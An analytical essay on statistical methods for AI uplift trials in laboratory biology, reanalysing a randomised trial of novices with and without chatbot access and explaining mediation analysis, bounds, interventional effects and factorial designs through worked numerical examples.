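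The researchers also held a step inside the laboratory fixed by supplying the components for virus production. Participants didn't have to use anything they had made in the cloning task, so they could fail at cloning and still succeed at virus production. If AI had helped them make a better product in the cloning task, that product could not have improved their virus production. Help with cell culture could have, because participants who failed at cell culture could not go on to virus production.

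### The main result and its low power

In the main result, 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the ratio to 1.18. The p-value of 0.759 comes from a one-sided test of whether AI raised the completion rate, so it would also have been high if AI had lowered that rate.

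The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference of 21.6 percentage points. The interval for the observed difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, which rules out a difference close to that size. But the planned rates also imply a ratio of 2.15, which is inside the interval for the ratio. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, expresses some confidence that there was no large effect. That is right for the difference in percentage points, but the trial can't exclude a doubling of the success rate.

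Cloning and virus production were much harder than expected. In the simulations behind the plan, 53% of people without AI succeeded at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. In the trial, the rates were 55%, 18% and 12%. Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. By the standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require about 320 people per arm.

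Active Site explains why the result for the core sequence differs from the results for individual tasks by pointing out that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the others, about one person without AI and one or two with it would have completed all three. The actual numbers were five and four, because the same people tended to succeed at each task. Of the nine who succeeded at virus production without AI, five also completed the other two core tasks, although only 18% of the whole arm succeeded at cloning. The cell culture gate explains part of this, and differences in ability probably explain much of the rest. Ability is the variable U in the causal graph, and it makes comparisons among people who reached a given step unreliable.

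After seeing how few people had completed the sequence, the researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, so it uses data from each task to help estimate the effects on the others. It also allows for differences in skill between participants. For a "typical" task, it gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from about a quarter fewer successes with AI to more than two and a half times as many. Nearly four-fifths of the successes in the data came from micropipetting and cell culture, so this ratio isn't an estimate for the core sequence.

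### Comparing whole arms at each step

Intermediate results can support a fair comparison if everyone assigned to an arm stays in it, and people who never got to a step count as not having reached it. The researchers divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm got that far. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, presumably from a coarser count.)

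This is weaker evidence than it looks because the 22 comparisons are not independent. Someone who completes a task counts at every step of it, so if the AI arm gets an early lead, it will tend to stay ahead at later steps even if AI doesn't help with them.

The researchers' statistical model avoids counting people repeatedly by using only the furthest step each person reached in each task:

log odds of getting beyond step k = a(k) + b × T

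Here a(k) reflects how hard it is to get past step k, and b is the effect of AI access, which is the same at every step in this model. The estimated probability that b is positive ranges from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. These estimates suggest that AI access helps, but a constant effect fits the cloning task badly, because the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last, where it was behind.

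Time to success can also be compared across all participants. If people who never succeeded at cell culture are counted as taking the full 53 days, the average was 33 days with AI and 39 without, a difference of 6 days (95% confidence interval 1 to 11). This is probably the clearest benefit in the trial. The paper also reports that people needed a median of three attempts to succeed at cell culture with AI and four without, but that comparison can only include people who succeeded, so it selects participants by their outcome.

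The trial also recorded some of the steps before hands-on work. People with AI ran fewer web searches, so AI partly replaced searching. In the cloning task, they first requested materials sooner, but both arms made correct requests at similar rates. AI seems to have helped people start sooner without making them much better at choosing what they needed. A study that recorded only whether people had requested materials would have made AI look more useful for planning than it was.

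Bad advice from the models may partly explain why people made requests sooner but did not get them right more often. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of the participants' chat transcripts by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. It finds that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and contrasts a mid-2025 model that recommends the wrong materials and method with a 2026 model that recommends the right ones. The frequency of bad advice weakens the common interpretation that the trial found little benefit because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily convey.

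Hong and colleagues also have some evidence for the tacit knowledge explanation. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Both explanations could be true, but the transcripts don't show how much each one matters, because they record what advice people received and not how the same people would have done with better advice. Giving corrected advice to a random subset of participants would answer that question.

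### From milestone to success

For each of the four later tasks, the researchers defined a milestone short of full success. The counts below follow from the published percentages and reproduce the published risk ratios.

| Task | Reached milestone, without AI | Reached milestone, with AI | Succeeded, without AI | Succeeded, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 of 76 | 58 of 77 | 42 | 53 |
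| Cloning | 18 of 76 | 22 of 77 | 14 | 12 |
| Virus production | 10 of 76 | 10 of 77 | 9 | 14 |
| RNA quantification | 7 of 76 | 14 of 77 | 5 | 8 |

Dividing the number of successes by the number of people who reached the milestone can mislead about where AI helped. In cloning, 14 of the 18 people who reached the milestone without AI went on to succeed (78%), compared with 12 of 22 with AI (55%). In RNA quantification, the figures are 5 of 7 (71%) and 8 of 14 (57%). These two results could suggest that AI helps people start but not finish. In cell culture, the figures are 42 of 49 (86%) and 53 of 58 (91%), which could suggest that AI helps through to the end.

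None of these comparisons shows that AI helped or harmed, because AI may have changed who reached the milestone. The clearest case is RNA quantification, where 7 people reached the milestone without AI and 5 of them succeeded, while 14 reached it with AI and 8 succeeded. Suppose the same seven people would have reached it with or without AI, and five of them would have succeeded either way. Then AI brought seven more people to the milestone, and three of them succeeded. The success rate after the milestone would have fallen from 71% to 57% even though AI held nobody back.

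In cloning, a change in who reached the milestone can't be the whole explanation, because the AI arm also had two fewer successes overall. If 18 of the AI arm's 22 people would have reached the milestone without AI, the success rate among those 18 depends on how the other four did. If all four failed, 12 of the 18 succeeded, compared with 14 of 18 in the control arm. If all four succeeded, only 8 of the 18 did. Both figures suggest that AI hurt performance, but the more favourable one is only two people below the control arm.

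The same method suggests a benefit in cell culture. If 49 of the 58 people would have reached the milestone anyway, between 44 and 49 of them succeeded with AI, compared with 42 without it, so the smallest possible gap is again two people. Differences that small can easily arise by chance. The method also assumes that AI never stopped anyone from reaching the milestone, which is doubtful because the models often gave wrong advice. Even if one ignores the selection problem, two-sided exact tests on the success rates after the milestone give p-values of 0.19 for cloning, 0.66 for RNA quantification and 0.38 for cell culture.

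In cell culture, people with AI succeeded sooner on average. If they also reached the milestone sooner, they had more of the eight weeks left to finish, so some of the apparent help after the milestone could be a result of help before it.

For virus production the division makes no sense, because 14 people succeeded with AI but only 10 reached the milestone. At least four people must have succeeded without recording the milestone. The milestone measured a different property of the work from the final test, so not everyone had to reach it to succeed. Anyone planning to analyse intermediate steps should check that each one is necessary for the next, and treat any that isn't as a separate outcome.

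### The gate before virus production

Without AI, 9 of 76 people succeeded at virus production (11.8%). With AI, 14 of 77 did (18.2%). The ratio is 1.54, and its interval runs from 0.72 to 3.29. Because participants needed to succeed at cell culture first, it is possible to split the ratio into two factors:

1.54 = 1.25 × 1.23

The first factor compares the share of each arm that succeeded at cell culture (68.8% with AI and 55.3% without). The second compares success at virus production among the people who had succeeded at cell culture (14 of 53, or 26%, with AI and 9 of 42, or 21%, without).

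The arithmetic is correct, but only the first factor compares whole arms as the researchers assigned them. The second compares 53 people with 42 people who may differ from them in skill. If 42 of the 53 would have succeeded at cell culture without AI, and the other 11 succeeded because of it, then anywhere from 3 to 14 of those 42 could be among the 14 people who succeeded at virus production, a rate of between 7% and 33%. The control arm's rate was 21%, so AI could have done anything from lowering the 42 people's rate by 14 points to raising it by 12, even before allowing for chance.

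AI may also have given people more time for virus production by helping them finish cell culture sooner. The comparison of whole arms includes this benefit. A study that started everyone on virus production on the same day would exclude it and show whether AI helps with virus production itself.

Hong and colleagues warn that for individual tasks they "cannot cleanly separate" the effect of AI assistance from the effects of how hard a task was, who chose to attempt it, who had passed the task required before it, and when it opened. This is a real problem for comparisons between tasks. RNA quantification had few successes, for example, but it also opened late, so its low rate doesn't show that it was the hardest task. The warning is too strong, though, if it means that the trial can't estimate AI's effect on any single task, because random assignment still makes the comparison between whole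 arms fair for each task as the trial ran it. That comparison can't separate the effect of AI's help with the task itself from the effect of more participants reaching the task or reaching it sooner.

### The attendance filter

For cell culture, the p-value is 0.059 when the analysis includes all participants and 0.025 when it includes only those who met the trial's attendance rule. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05, so the benefit is significant only in the second analysis.

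The second, per-protocol analysis includes only participants who used their assigned tools at least once and attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, or who succeeded at all five tasks early. This excluded 12 people from the control arm and 13 from the AI arm, leaving 64 in each. Two of the people excluded from each arm had succeeded at cell culture, so the AI arm still has 11 more successes than the control arm. The estimated benefit grows from about 14 percentage points to 17 because the same 11 successes are divided by a smaller number of participants.

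People who are doing badly are probably more likely to miss sessions, and AI could affect who does badly. Almost equal numbers were removed from each arm, but they may not have been the same kinds of people. The exception for people who had succeeded at all five tasks also makes inclusion depend on the outcome, though at most nine people could have qualified that way, since only nine completed even the three core tasks. An independent committee decided who met the rule without knowing their arm, which prevents favouritism but not the bias that arises if AI affected attendance.

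The researchers rightly treated the analysis of all participants as the main one. Even in that analysis, the evidence for cell culture is weaker than it may seem from the p-value of 0.059. The test was one-sided, and a two-sided p-value would be about twice as large. The researchers also tested five individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests. They argue that each task reflects a distinct skill, which is a reasonable defence of reporting the results separately, but running five tests still raises the chance of at least one false positive.

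Rule-breaking affected the results much less. Four control participants admitted using AI during the study, each in at most a quarter of sessions, and seven others didn't answer. Two people in the AI arm left within 48 hours without using it. Dividing the cell culture effect by the difference in AI use between the arms, as in the formula for compliers, raises it from about 14 points to 15, or to 16 if all seven who didn't answer had used AI. Rule-breaking on this scale can't explain the lack of benefit on the core sequence.

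### The reasoning test and the heavy users

The researchers also looked for characteristics that predicted success at cell culture. The best predictor was the score on a non-verbal reasoning test. Each one-standard-deviation increase in score was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success. But participants took the test at the end of the study, and only 127 of the 153 have a score.

Eight weeks with a chatbot probably didn't change anyone's reasoning ability much, but it might have affected how tired or motivated people were on the last day and, more importantly, who was still there to take the test. The average scores were similar, 114.4 with AI and 115.5 without, but that doesn't rule out a difference in who stayed. Giving the test on the first day would have avoided the problem.

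The comparison of heavy and light AI users is too imprecise to show that heavier users did no better. Participants generated anywhere from almost no text to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) with the models. Hong and colleagues write that people who used the models more did not perform better, and see this as evidence against a simple relationship between dose and response. But a one-standard-deviation increase in use went with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with nearly triple the odds. Participants also chose their own level of use, as in the earlier example about prompts.

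The data on image uploads have the same limits. About 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model diagnose a problem at the bench. The number of images uploaded did not predict success, but people may upload images mainly when something has gone wrong. To find out whether images help, researchers would have to encourage or teach a randomly chosen half of the AI arm to use them.

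### Forecasts, replies and the missing repeat

Most experts had expected a larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest to the results, with medians of 8% and 16%, while the virologists' medians were 30% and 40%.

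The survey also asked for the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate. Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked what people would conclude if a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would therefore raise the estimated overall risk to only about double the initial 0.3%. Forecasters were presumably allowing for outbreaks unrelated to AI and using their own judgement about the steps that the trial doesn't measure.

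Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, sets out its limits in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He says the trial might underestimate what AI can do outside it, because many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and because other people could later build tools that make the models more useful. He still considers the result informative, partly because it established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. That seems right, although the control arm's 6.6% completion rate is imprecise because it rests on only five completions.

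Righetti recommends running trials like this about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, but METR says that most of the costs are fixed and that letting participants use another model is straightforward. Comparing two models would be harder because each would need its own arm, and arms of this size were already too small to detect a doubling.

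No published physical trial seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. Chan and colleagues still relied on it as evidence on laboratory uplift in their September 2026 review, and Rodriguez and colleagues compared the advice models give, not what novices achieve with it. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If the rate without AI stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 650 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting even the larger difference forecast for 2030.

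## Estimating how much of the effect passes through a step

In the laboratory trial, more people with AI than without it succeeded at cell culture, and more also succeeded at the later step of virus production. *Mediation analysis* is a family of statistical methods that try to work out how much of the second difference came from the first when researchers have randomised only AI access. The methods estimate the part of AI's effect that passes through the earlier step (the natural indirect effect) and the part that does not (the natural direct effect). They rely on assumptions about who reaches a step, and randomising AI access does not make those assumptions true.

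### The product method

The best-known version dates from a 1986 article by the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny. It fits two straight-line equations to the data:

M = a₀ + a × T + error

Y = c₀ + c × T + b × M + error

The indirect effect is a × b, where a is the change in the share of people who reach the step due to AI access, and b is the difference in success between people in the same arm who did and did not reach it. The direct effect, c, is the rest of AI's total effect on success.

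Baron and Kenny also told researchers to check first that the treatment affects the outcome at all. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) shows that this check is unnecessary, because the direct and indirect effects can cancel. Suppose that in the materials example the AI still raised the share of people with materials from 20% to 50%, but its bad advice cut the later success rate of those who had them from 20% to 8%. Then 4% would succeed in each arm, and a trial would show no uplift. The natural indirect effect would be +2.4 percentage points and the natural direct effect −2.4, so a model that gave the same help with materials but better advice afterwards could be much more dangerous.

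The product method gives wrong estimates when AI changes how much the step adds to the success rate. In the original materials example, having materials adds 20 points to the success rate without AI and 24 points with it. The equation has only one b, which comes out at about 22.4. The method therefore gives an indirect effect of 6.7 points and a direct effect of 1.3, while the natural effects are 7.2 and 0.8. Adding an interaction term, h × T × M, to the second equation corrects this. The indirect effect with the AI in place is then a × (b + h), or 30% × 24 points = 7.2 points.

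When the outcome is yes or no, a straight line can predict success rates below 0% or above 100%, so analysts usually switch to logistic regression, which models the log odds of success. But multiplying two of its coefficients doesn't give a change in the success rate. In the materials example, the coefficient for materials would be infinite, because nobody succeeds without them.

Adding an interaction term or using a better model for yes-or-no outcomes does not remove confounding between the step and the outcome. In the skill example, where AI helps more unskilled people reach a step and has no effect after that, the true direct effect is 0 and the true indirect effect is +2 points. The product method gives −5.6 and +7.6. It overstates how much reaching the step helps, because people who reach it are also more skilled.

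Even the correct average value of the step would not rescue the product. If researchers placed everyone at the step, 30% would succeed, so the step is worth 30 points on average. AI gets an extra 20% of people there, and 20% × 30 points = 6 points, still three times the truth. The extra people are all unskilled, and for them the step is worth only 10 points. Freire, in *Lecture 20*, of a course on experiments, gives the general rule:

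average of (aᵢ × bᵢ) = average aᵢ × average bᵢ + covariance of aᵢ and bᵢ

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two effects for one person. In the skill example the covariance is −4 points, and 6 − 4 = 2. A trial that randomises only access cannot estimate this covariance without further assumptions.

### What has to be assumed

Imai and colleagues state conditions under which a trial's data do determine the natural effects. Let X stand for everything measured before assignment, and let ⊥ mean "is statistically independent of". For t and t′ equal to 0 or 1, and for every value m of the step, they assume:

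{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X

The upper line says that among people with the same X, the arm a person is in is unrelated to how she would do under any condition. Randomising access guarantees this. The lower line says that among people in the same arm with the same X, reaching the step is unrelated to how well a person would do with or without it. In other words, the step is as good as random. There must also be some chance, for every kind of person in each arm, of both reaching the step and not reaching it. (If the outcome without the step is certain to be failure, analysts can do without examples of people who failed to reach it.)

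Randomising access can't guarantee the assumption in the lower line, because ability and effort still affect both who reaches the step and who succeeds afterwards. Nor can the data show when this assumption fails. Imai and colleagues prove that without it, the indirect effect in the straight-line model could be any number, however many people take part.

*Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) points out that randomising the step as well would not guarantee the assumption in the lower line either. Because t and t′ can differ, that assumption covers pairs of events that never occur together.

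### Combinations that no experiment can show

Both natural effects depend on the average of Y(1, M(0)), which no trial observes. To calculate it, analysts assume

Y(1, m) ⊥ M(0),

which statisticians call *cross-world independence* because it links a person's results in one "world", with the AI, to her behaviour in another, without it. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, explain that a direct check would need each person to go through both conditions, with everything reset in between. An uplift trial can't do that, since nobody can unlearn what a chatbot taught her.

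Andrews and Didelez show that the assumption can fail even when the step looks random within each arm. They imagine a gene that slows walking unless people have knee surgery. Surgery removes that problem, but carriers then scar badly, which lowers their quality of life. Neither group shows confounding, because the gene affects only walking speed in people without surgery and only quality of life in people with it. But the people who would walk slowly without surgery are also the ones who would do worse after it. An uplift trial could have a similar hidden trait. People who dislike reading might plan badly without AI, plan as well as anyone with it, and then make mistakes at the bench because they trusted its summaries.

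In simulations of the knee example over a plausible range of values, the usual formula was off by at most about 4 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome. An error that size can still be a large share of a small effect. In one of the worst cases, the true direct effect was −5.5 points and the formula gave −1.7.

Critics conclude that effects that no experiment could show are a poor basis for decisions. Andrews and Didelez accept that the assumption is untestable and that no clear intervention produces Y(1, M(0)), but they think the analysis is worthwhile if researchers can use their knowledge of the subject to argue that the assumption is plausible. For AI, a stronger reply is that a trial of the restricted version of the model described earlier could test the prediction. If nobody can describe such a version, the critics have the stronger argument.

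One alternative assumption is that AI's direct effect on each person is the same whether or not she reaches the step. This helps little in studies of misuse. If nobody can succeed without the step, AI's direct effect is zero for people who don't reach it, and the assumption then makes it zero for everyone.

Analysts can also drop the assumption of cross-world independence and calculate the range of possible answers. In the materials example, 200 of every 1,000 people would obtain materials without AI. The estimate of 0.8 points for the natural direct effect depends on assuming that, with AI, those 200 would succeed at the same 24% rate as other people with materials. Without this assumption, all 200 might succeed, or none, and the effect could lie anywhere from −4 to +16 points. If we assume that AI never stops anyone from obtaining materials, the upper limit falls to +8, because only 120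 people in the AI arm succeed. A larger trial would not narrow these ranges. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting such bounds, which come from Robins and Richardson, because their width shows how much a precise answer depends on its assumptions. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) notes that this method does not always give the narrowest possible range.

### The formula and the procedure

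If the assumptions hold, the *mediation formula* gives the missing average:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ E[Y | T = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | T = 0)

where Σ means adding up over the values of m. The formula takes success rates at each value of the step from the AI arm and weights them by how common each value is in the control arm. When X matters, analysts do this separately for each kind of person and then average.

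In practice the procedure is as follows.

1. Model the step, predicting each person's chance of reaching it from AI access and X.
2. Model the outcome, predicting success from AI access, the step, the interaction between them, and X. If success is impossible without the step, fit this model only to people who reached it and set everyone else's chance to zero.
3. For every participant in both arms, use the models to predict her chance of success without AI, with AI, and with AI but with the chance of reaching the step that she would have had without it.
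4. Average each prediction over all participants. The direct effect is the third average minus the first, and the indirect effect is the second minus the third.
5. Draw a new sample of participants from each arm, with replacement, and repeat the whole calculation. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. This is called *bootstrapping*.

Imai and colleagues provide free software for estimating how much of an effect passes through a step. The software can't determine whether the step came before the outcome, because that depends on the study's design. For instance, a test of understanding given on the last day of a trial may partly measure what people learned by succeeding.

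### The skill example again

In the skill example, 700 of 1,000 people with AI reach the step, and 230 of those 700 (32.9%) succeed. Without AI, 500 people reach it and 210 succeed. An analyst who had not measured skill would multiply 32.9% by the 50% who reach the step without AI, and estimate E[Y(1, M(0))] as 16.4%. The direct effect would then be 16.4% − 21% = −4.6 points, and the indirect effect 23% − 16.4% = +6.6 points.

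The mistake is to apply the 32.9% success rate to people who would reach the step by themselves. Of those people, 42% would succeed. The 32.9% rate is lower because it includes the 200 extra unskilled people.

If the researchers tested skill before assignment, they could use the formula within each group. For skilled people it gives 80% × 50% = 40%, and for unskilled people 20% × 10% = 2%. The average is 21%, the same as in the control arm, so the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is +2 points.

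| Method | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product method | −5.6 | +7.6 | +2.0 |
| Mediation formula, skill unmeasured | −4.6 | +6.6 | +2.0 |
| Mediation formula, imperfect skill test | −2.9 | +4.9 | +2.0 |
| Mediation formula, exact skill test | 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

All four pairs add up to the correct total, so a correct sum is no evidence that the split is correct. The third row is for a hypothetical test that puts 80% of people in the right group. Even a test that accurate removes only about a third of the error. Researchers who want to split an effect should therefore put a good deal of effort into measuring ability before the trial, preferably with tasks similar to the later work.

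### When AI changes the confounder

Suppose AI improves people's understanding of a task, and understanding helps them both to obtain materials and to do the later work. Understanding then confounds the relationship between obtaining materials and success, and is itself affected by AI. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes this problem in a medical study. Omitting such a variable leaves the confounding in place, but the usual adjustment controls for something the treatment changed. Researchers can test whether AI affected understanding, but they can't ensure that it didn't. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) makes this point about such variables in general.

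Even perfect measurement of understanding is not enough to estimate how much of the effect passes through a step. In an invented trial with 1,000 people in each arm, 500 understand the task without AI and 700 understand it with AI, which helps in no other way. People who understand the task have a 60% chance of obtaining materials, and the others have a 20% chance. No one succeeds without materials. Among people who obtain them, 50% of those who understand the task succeed, compared with 10% of the others. The control arm has 160 successes and the AI arm has 216, a total effect of 5.6 percentage points.

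Two quite different accounts of the AI fit these figures:

- The AI brings understanding to 200 people who would have lacked it and confuses nobody. The natural direct effect is then +1.6 points and the indirect effect through materials is +4.0.
- The AI brings understanding to 400 people and confuses 200 who would have managed without it. The direct effect is then −1.6 points and the indirect effect +7.2.

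Every count in each arm is the same under both accounts, so more data from this trial could not show which is correct. The natural effects depend on what the same person would understand both with and without AI, because they combine materials that reflect her understanding in one condition with later work that reflects her understanding in the other.

An analyst could settle on the first account by assuming that the AI never worsens anyone's understanding, but the wrong advice in the laboratory trial makes that assumption doubtful. It is usually safer to treat understanding and materials as a single step. In this example, the trial can show that the whole 5.6 points passes through the two together, but not how much passes through materials.

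### Interventional effects

In 2014, VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins proposed effects that researchers can estimate even when the treatment changes a confounder, provided that they have measured it and nothing else confounds the step and the outcome. As *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains, natural effects give each person her own value of the step, while *interventional* effects give her a value drawn at random from the distribution among people with the same X. If G₀ is a random draw from the distribution without AI and G₁ a draw from the distribution with AI, then

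interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G₀)] − E[Y(0, G₀)]

interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G₁)] − E[Y(1, G₀)].

In the trial with understanding, 40% of people obtain materials without AI and 48% with it. If everyone had materials, 30% would succeed without AI and 38% with it. The interventional direct effect is 40% × 8 points = 3.2 points, and the indirect effect is 8% × 38 points = 3.0 points. Both accounts of the AI give the same figures.

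But 3.2 + 3.0 is 6.2, not the total effect of 5.6. The random draw causes the mismatch because it assigns materials to people regardless of whether they understand the task. With materials assigned this way, only 12% of people without AI would succeed, whereas 16% actually do.

The shuffling can also create an indirect effect when no individual has one. Suppose that in the skill example unskilled people never succeeded, even after reaching the step. AI would help more of them reach the step but change nobody's result. Yet if X did not include skill, the interventional indirect effect would be 5 points, because the random draw would give some of the extra places at the step to skilled people, half of whom succeed. Rubinstein and colleagues say that the relation between interventional effects and individual mechanisms is unclear. This is a serious problem for a misuse study, because a report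 of 5 points of uplift through a step would alarm readers even though the AI had helped no one succeed.

These effects are more convincing as predictions about a policy that would actually change how common a step is. Rubinstein and colleagues describe an analysis of breast cancer which estimated that the gap in survival between richer and poorer women would halve if poorer women had the same pattern of screening and treatment. They also use a version for two steps that does add up to the total and doesn't require researchers to know which step comes first. For the trial with understanding, this version gives 0 points directly, 2.4 through materials, 3.8 through understanding, and −0.6 for the change in how closely materials and understanding go together. It is hard to say what anyone should do about the last item.

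### How strong hidden confounding would have to be

Since no trial can confirm that the step is as good as random, analysts should work out how wrong that assumption would have to be to change their conclusion. Imagine the skill example again, with skill unmeasured and a reported direct effect of −4.6 points. Assume, as in the earlier bounds for this example, that 500 of the 700 people who reach the step with AI would have done so anyway. If s is the share of those 500 who succeed, then

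direct effect = 50% × s − 21%

indirect effect = 23% − 50% × s.

| Success among the 500 who would reach the step anyway | Success among the 200 brought there by AI | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.9% | 32.9% | −4.6 | +6.6 |
| 38% | 20% | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| 42% | 10% | 0 | +2.0 |
| 46% | 0% | +2.0 | 0 |

The top row gives the mediation formula's estimate, which assumes both groups are equally able. The apparent harm disappears if the people AI brought to the step succeed 10% of the time and the others 42%. A gap that large is conceivable between novices who needed help and people who didn't, so a careful analyst would not report that AI hinders the later work. The indirect effect is less sensitive to the assumption, since it falls to zero only if all of the 200 fail. To judge which rows are realistic, researchers can look at how much success varies with a trait they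 did measure.

For the straight-line equations, Imai and colleagues represent hidden confounding by ρ, the correlation between the errors in the two equations, which is zero if there is no such confounding. A hidden trait that helps people both reach the step and succeed makes ρ positive. They apply this to an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one framing it as a matter of free speech and the other as a matter of public order. The public-order version lowered tolerance of the Klan by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. By the product method, an estimated 0.51 points of this passed through greater concern about public order.

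That indirect effect would keep its sign unless ρ were below −0.68, though it would stop being statistically significant at about −0.49. The obvious hidden trait is political conservatism, which probably increases both concern about order and tolerance of the Klan. It would make ρ positive, and correcting for it would make the indirect effect larger. The direction of the likely confounding therefore matters as much as its strength. In most uplift trials, the obvious hidden trait is ability, which would also make ρ positive, but correcting for it would usually shrink the indirect effect.

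This method covers only traits that people had before assignment, not confounders that AI itself changes, such as understanding in the earlier example. Andrews and Didelez knew of no sensitivity analysis for hidden traits like the gene in their knee example.

### Too few successes to split

A limited search found no uplift trial that reported a formal mediation analysis. Hong and colleagues report how far each arm got in each task, and Zhang and colleagues compare scores at intermediate checkpoints, but these comparisons between arms do not estimate how much of the effect passes through a step. Hong and colleagues limited even their subgroup analyses to cell culture because the later tasks had too few successes.

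Their published counts are enough to calculate what a split would have been. Because virus production required success at cell culture, the formula needs only the success rates at the two tasks. It divides the 6.3-point difference in virus production into 3.6 points through cell culture (the indirect effect) and 2.8 points by other routes (the direct effect), which don't quite add up because of rounding. The indirect effect is 57% of the total, but the approximate 95% intervals run from −1 to +8 points for the indirect effect and from −7 to +12 for the direct effect. These intervals account only for chance, not for differences in ability. The percentage is even less reliable, because its denominator, the total effect, might be zero or negative.

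Splitting the effect is meaningless for the core sequence, because one person's result can change the sign of the direct effect. If the step is success at cloning, 12 people with AI succeeded and four of them completed the sequence, while 14 people without AI succeeded and five of them completed it. The formula gives a direct effect of −0.4 percentage points. If one more of the 12 people with AI had completed the sequence, the direct effect would have been +1.1 points.

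Bootstrapping can't make up for missing successes, because the only successes it can redraw are the same four people, and about one redrawn AI arm in 60 would include none of them. Other approximations also do badly in small samples. Imai and colleagues simulated data that met all their assumptions and calculated 95% intervals for an indirect effect without assuming a particular shape for the data. The intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time with 50 participants and 92% with 500. Their outcome was a continuous score, which gives more information per person than a rare success.

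Splitting an effect into the part that passes through a step and the part that doesn't can require far more people than detecting the total effect. In the materials example, detecting the natural direct effect of 0.8 points would take about 5,700 people per arm, compared with about 180 for the total effect, even though nothing in that example confounds the step.

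## Randomising the intermediate step itself

Mediation analysis assumes that reaching a step is as good as random. Researchers can make this true by randomising who receives the step. That removes confounding by skill, but it requires a new assumption that a step works the same way whether researchers supply it or people achieve it themselves.

### Four arms

The basic design has four arms. Half the participants have AI access, and within each half the researchers supply the step to some people and leave the others to manage it themselves, all at random. This is a *factorial* design, meaning that it crosses every level of one factor with every level of another. In the materials example the success rates are:

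| | Materials left to participants | Materials supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4% | 20% |
| With AI | 12% | 24% |
| Effect of AI | 8 points | 4 points |

Political scientists call the gap between the two effects the *eliminated effect*, because it is the part of AI's effect that disappears when researchers fix the step:

eliminated effect = total effect − controlled direct effect = 8 − 4 = 4 points

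The natural indirect effect through materials in this example is 7.2 points, or 90% of the total uplift, even though supplying materials to everyone only halves the uplift. These figures differ because of an interaction between materials and the AI's later advice, which adds 4 points for someone who has materials and nothing for someone who doesn't. When participants have to find their own materials, only 20% would have had any without the AI. When the researchers supply everyone, the other 80% can use the advice too, which adds 80% × 4 = 3.2 points to the direct effect. Supplying materials therefore removes 7.2 points and adds 3.2, a net reduction of 4.

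The eliminated effect can be zero when most of the uplift passes through the step. Suppose the AI raised later success among people with materials from 20% to 32% instead of 24%. The total effect would be 16% − 4% = 12 points, and the effect with materials supplied would also be 32% − 20% = 12 points, so the eliminated effect would be zero. Yet the natural indirect effect would be 30% × 32% = 9.6 points. A small eliminated effect is therefore not evidence that the AI does little at that step.

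Without an interaction, the eliminated effect equals the indirect effect. In the skill example, AI only helps people reach the step. Its total effect is 2 points and its effect when everyone is placed at the step is zero, so the eliminated effect is 2 points, which is the true indirect effect. Researchers can find this without knowing anyone's skill, whereas the mediation formula without a skill test gave 6.6 points.

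### How many people this takes

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₀ with a two-sided 5% test, the approximate number of people per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

To detect a difference between two effects, the bracket has to include all four arms, and the denominator becomes the square of the gap between the effects. In the materials example this gives:

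| Question | Calculation | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI help when the step is open? (4% and 12%) | 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.08² | about 180 |
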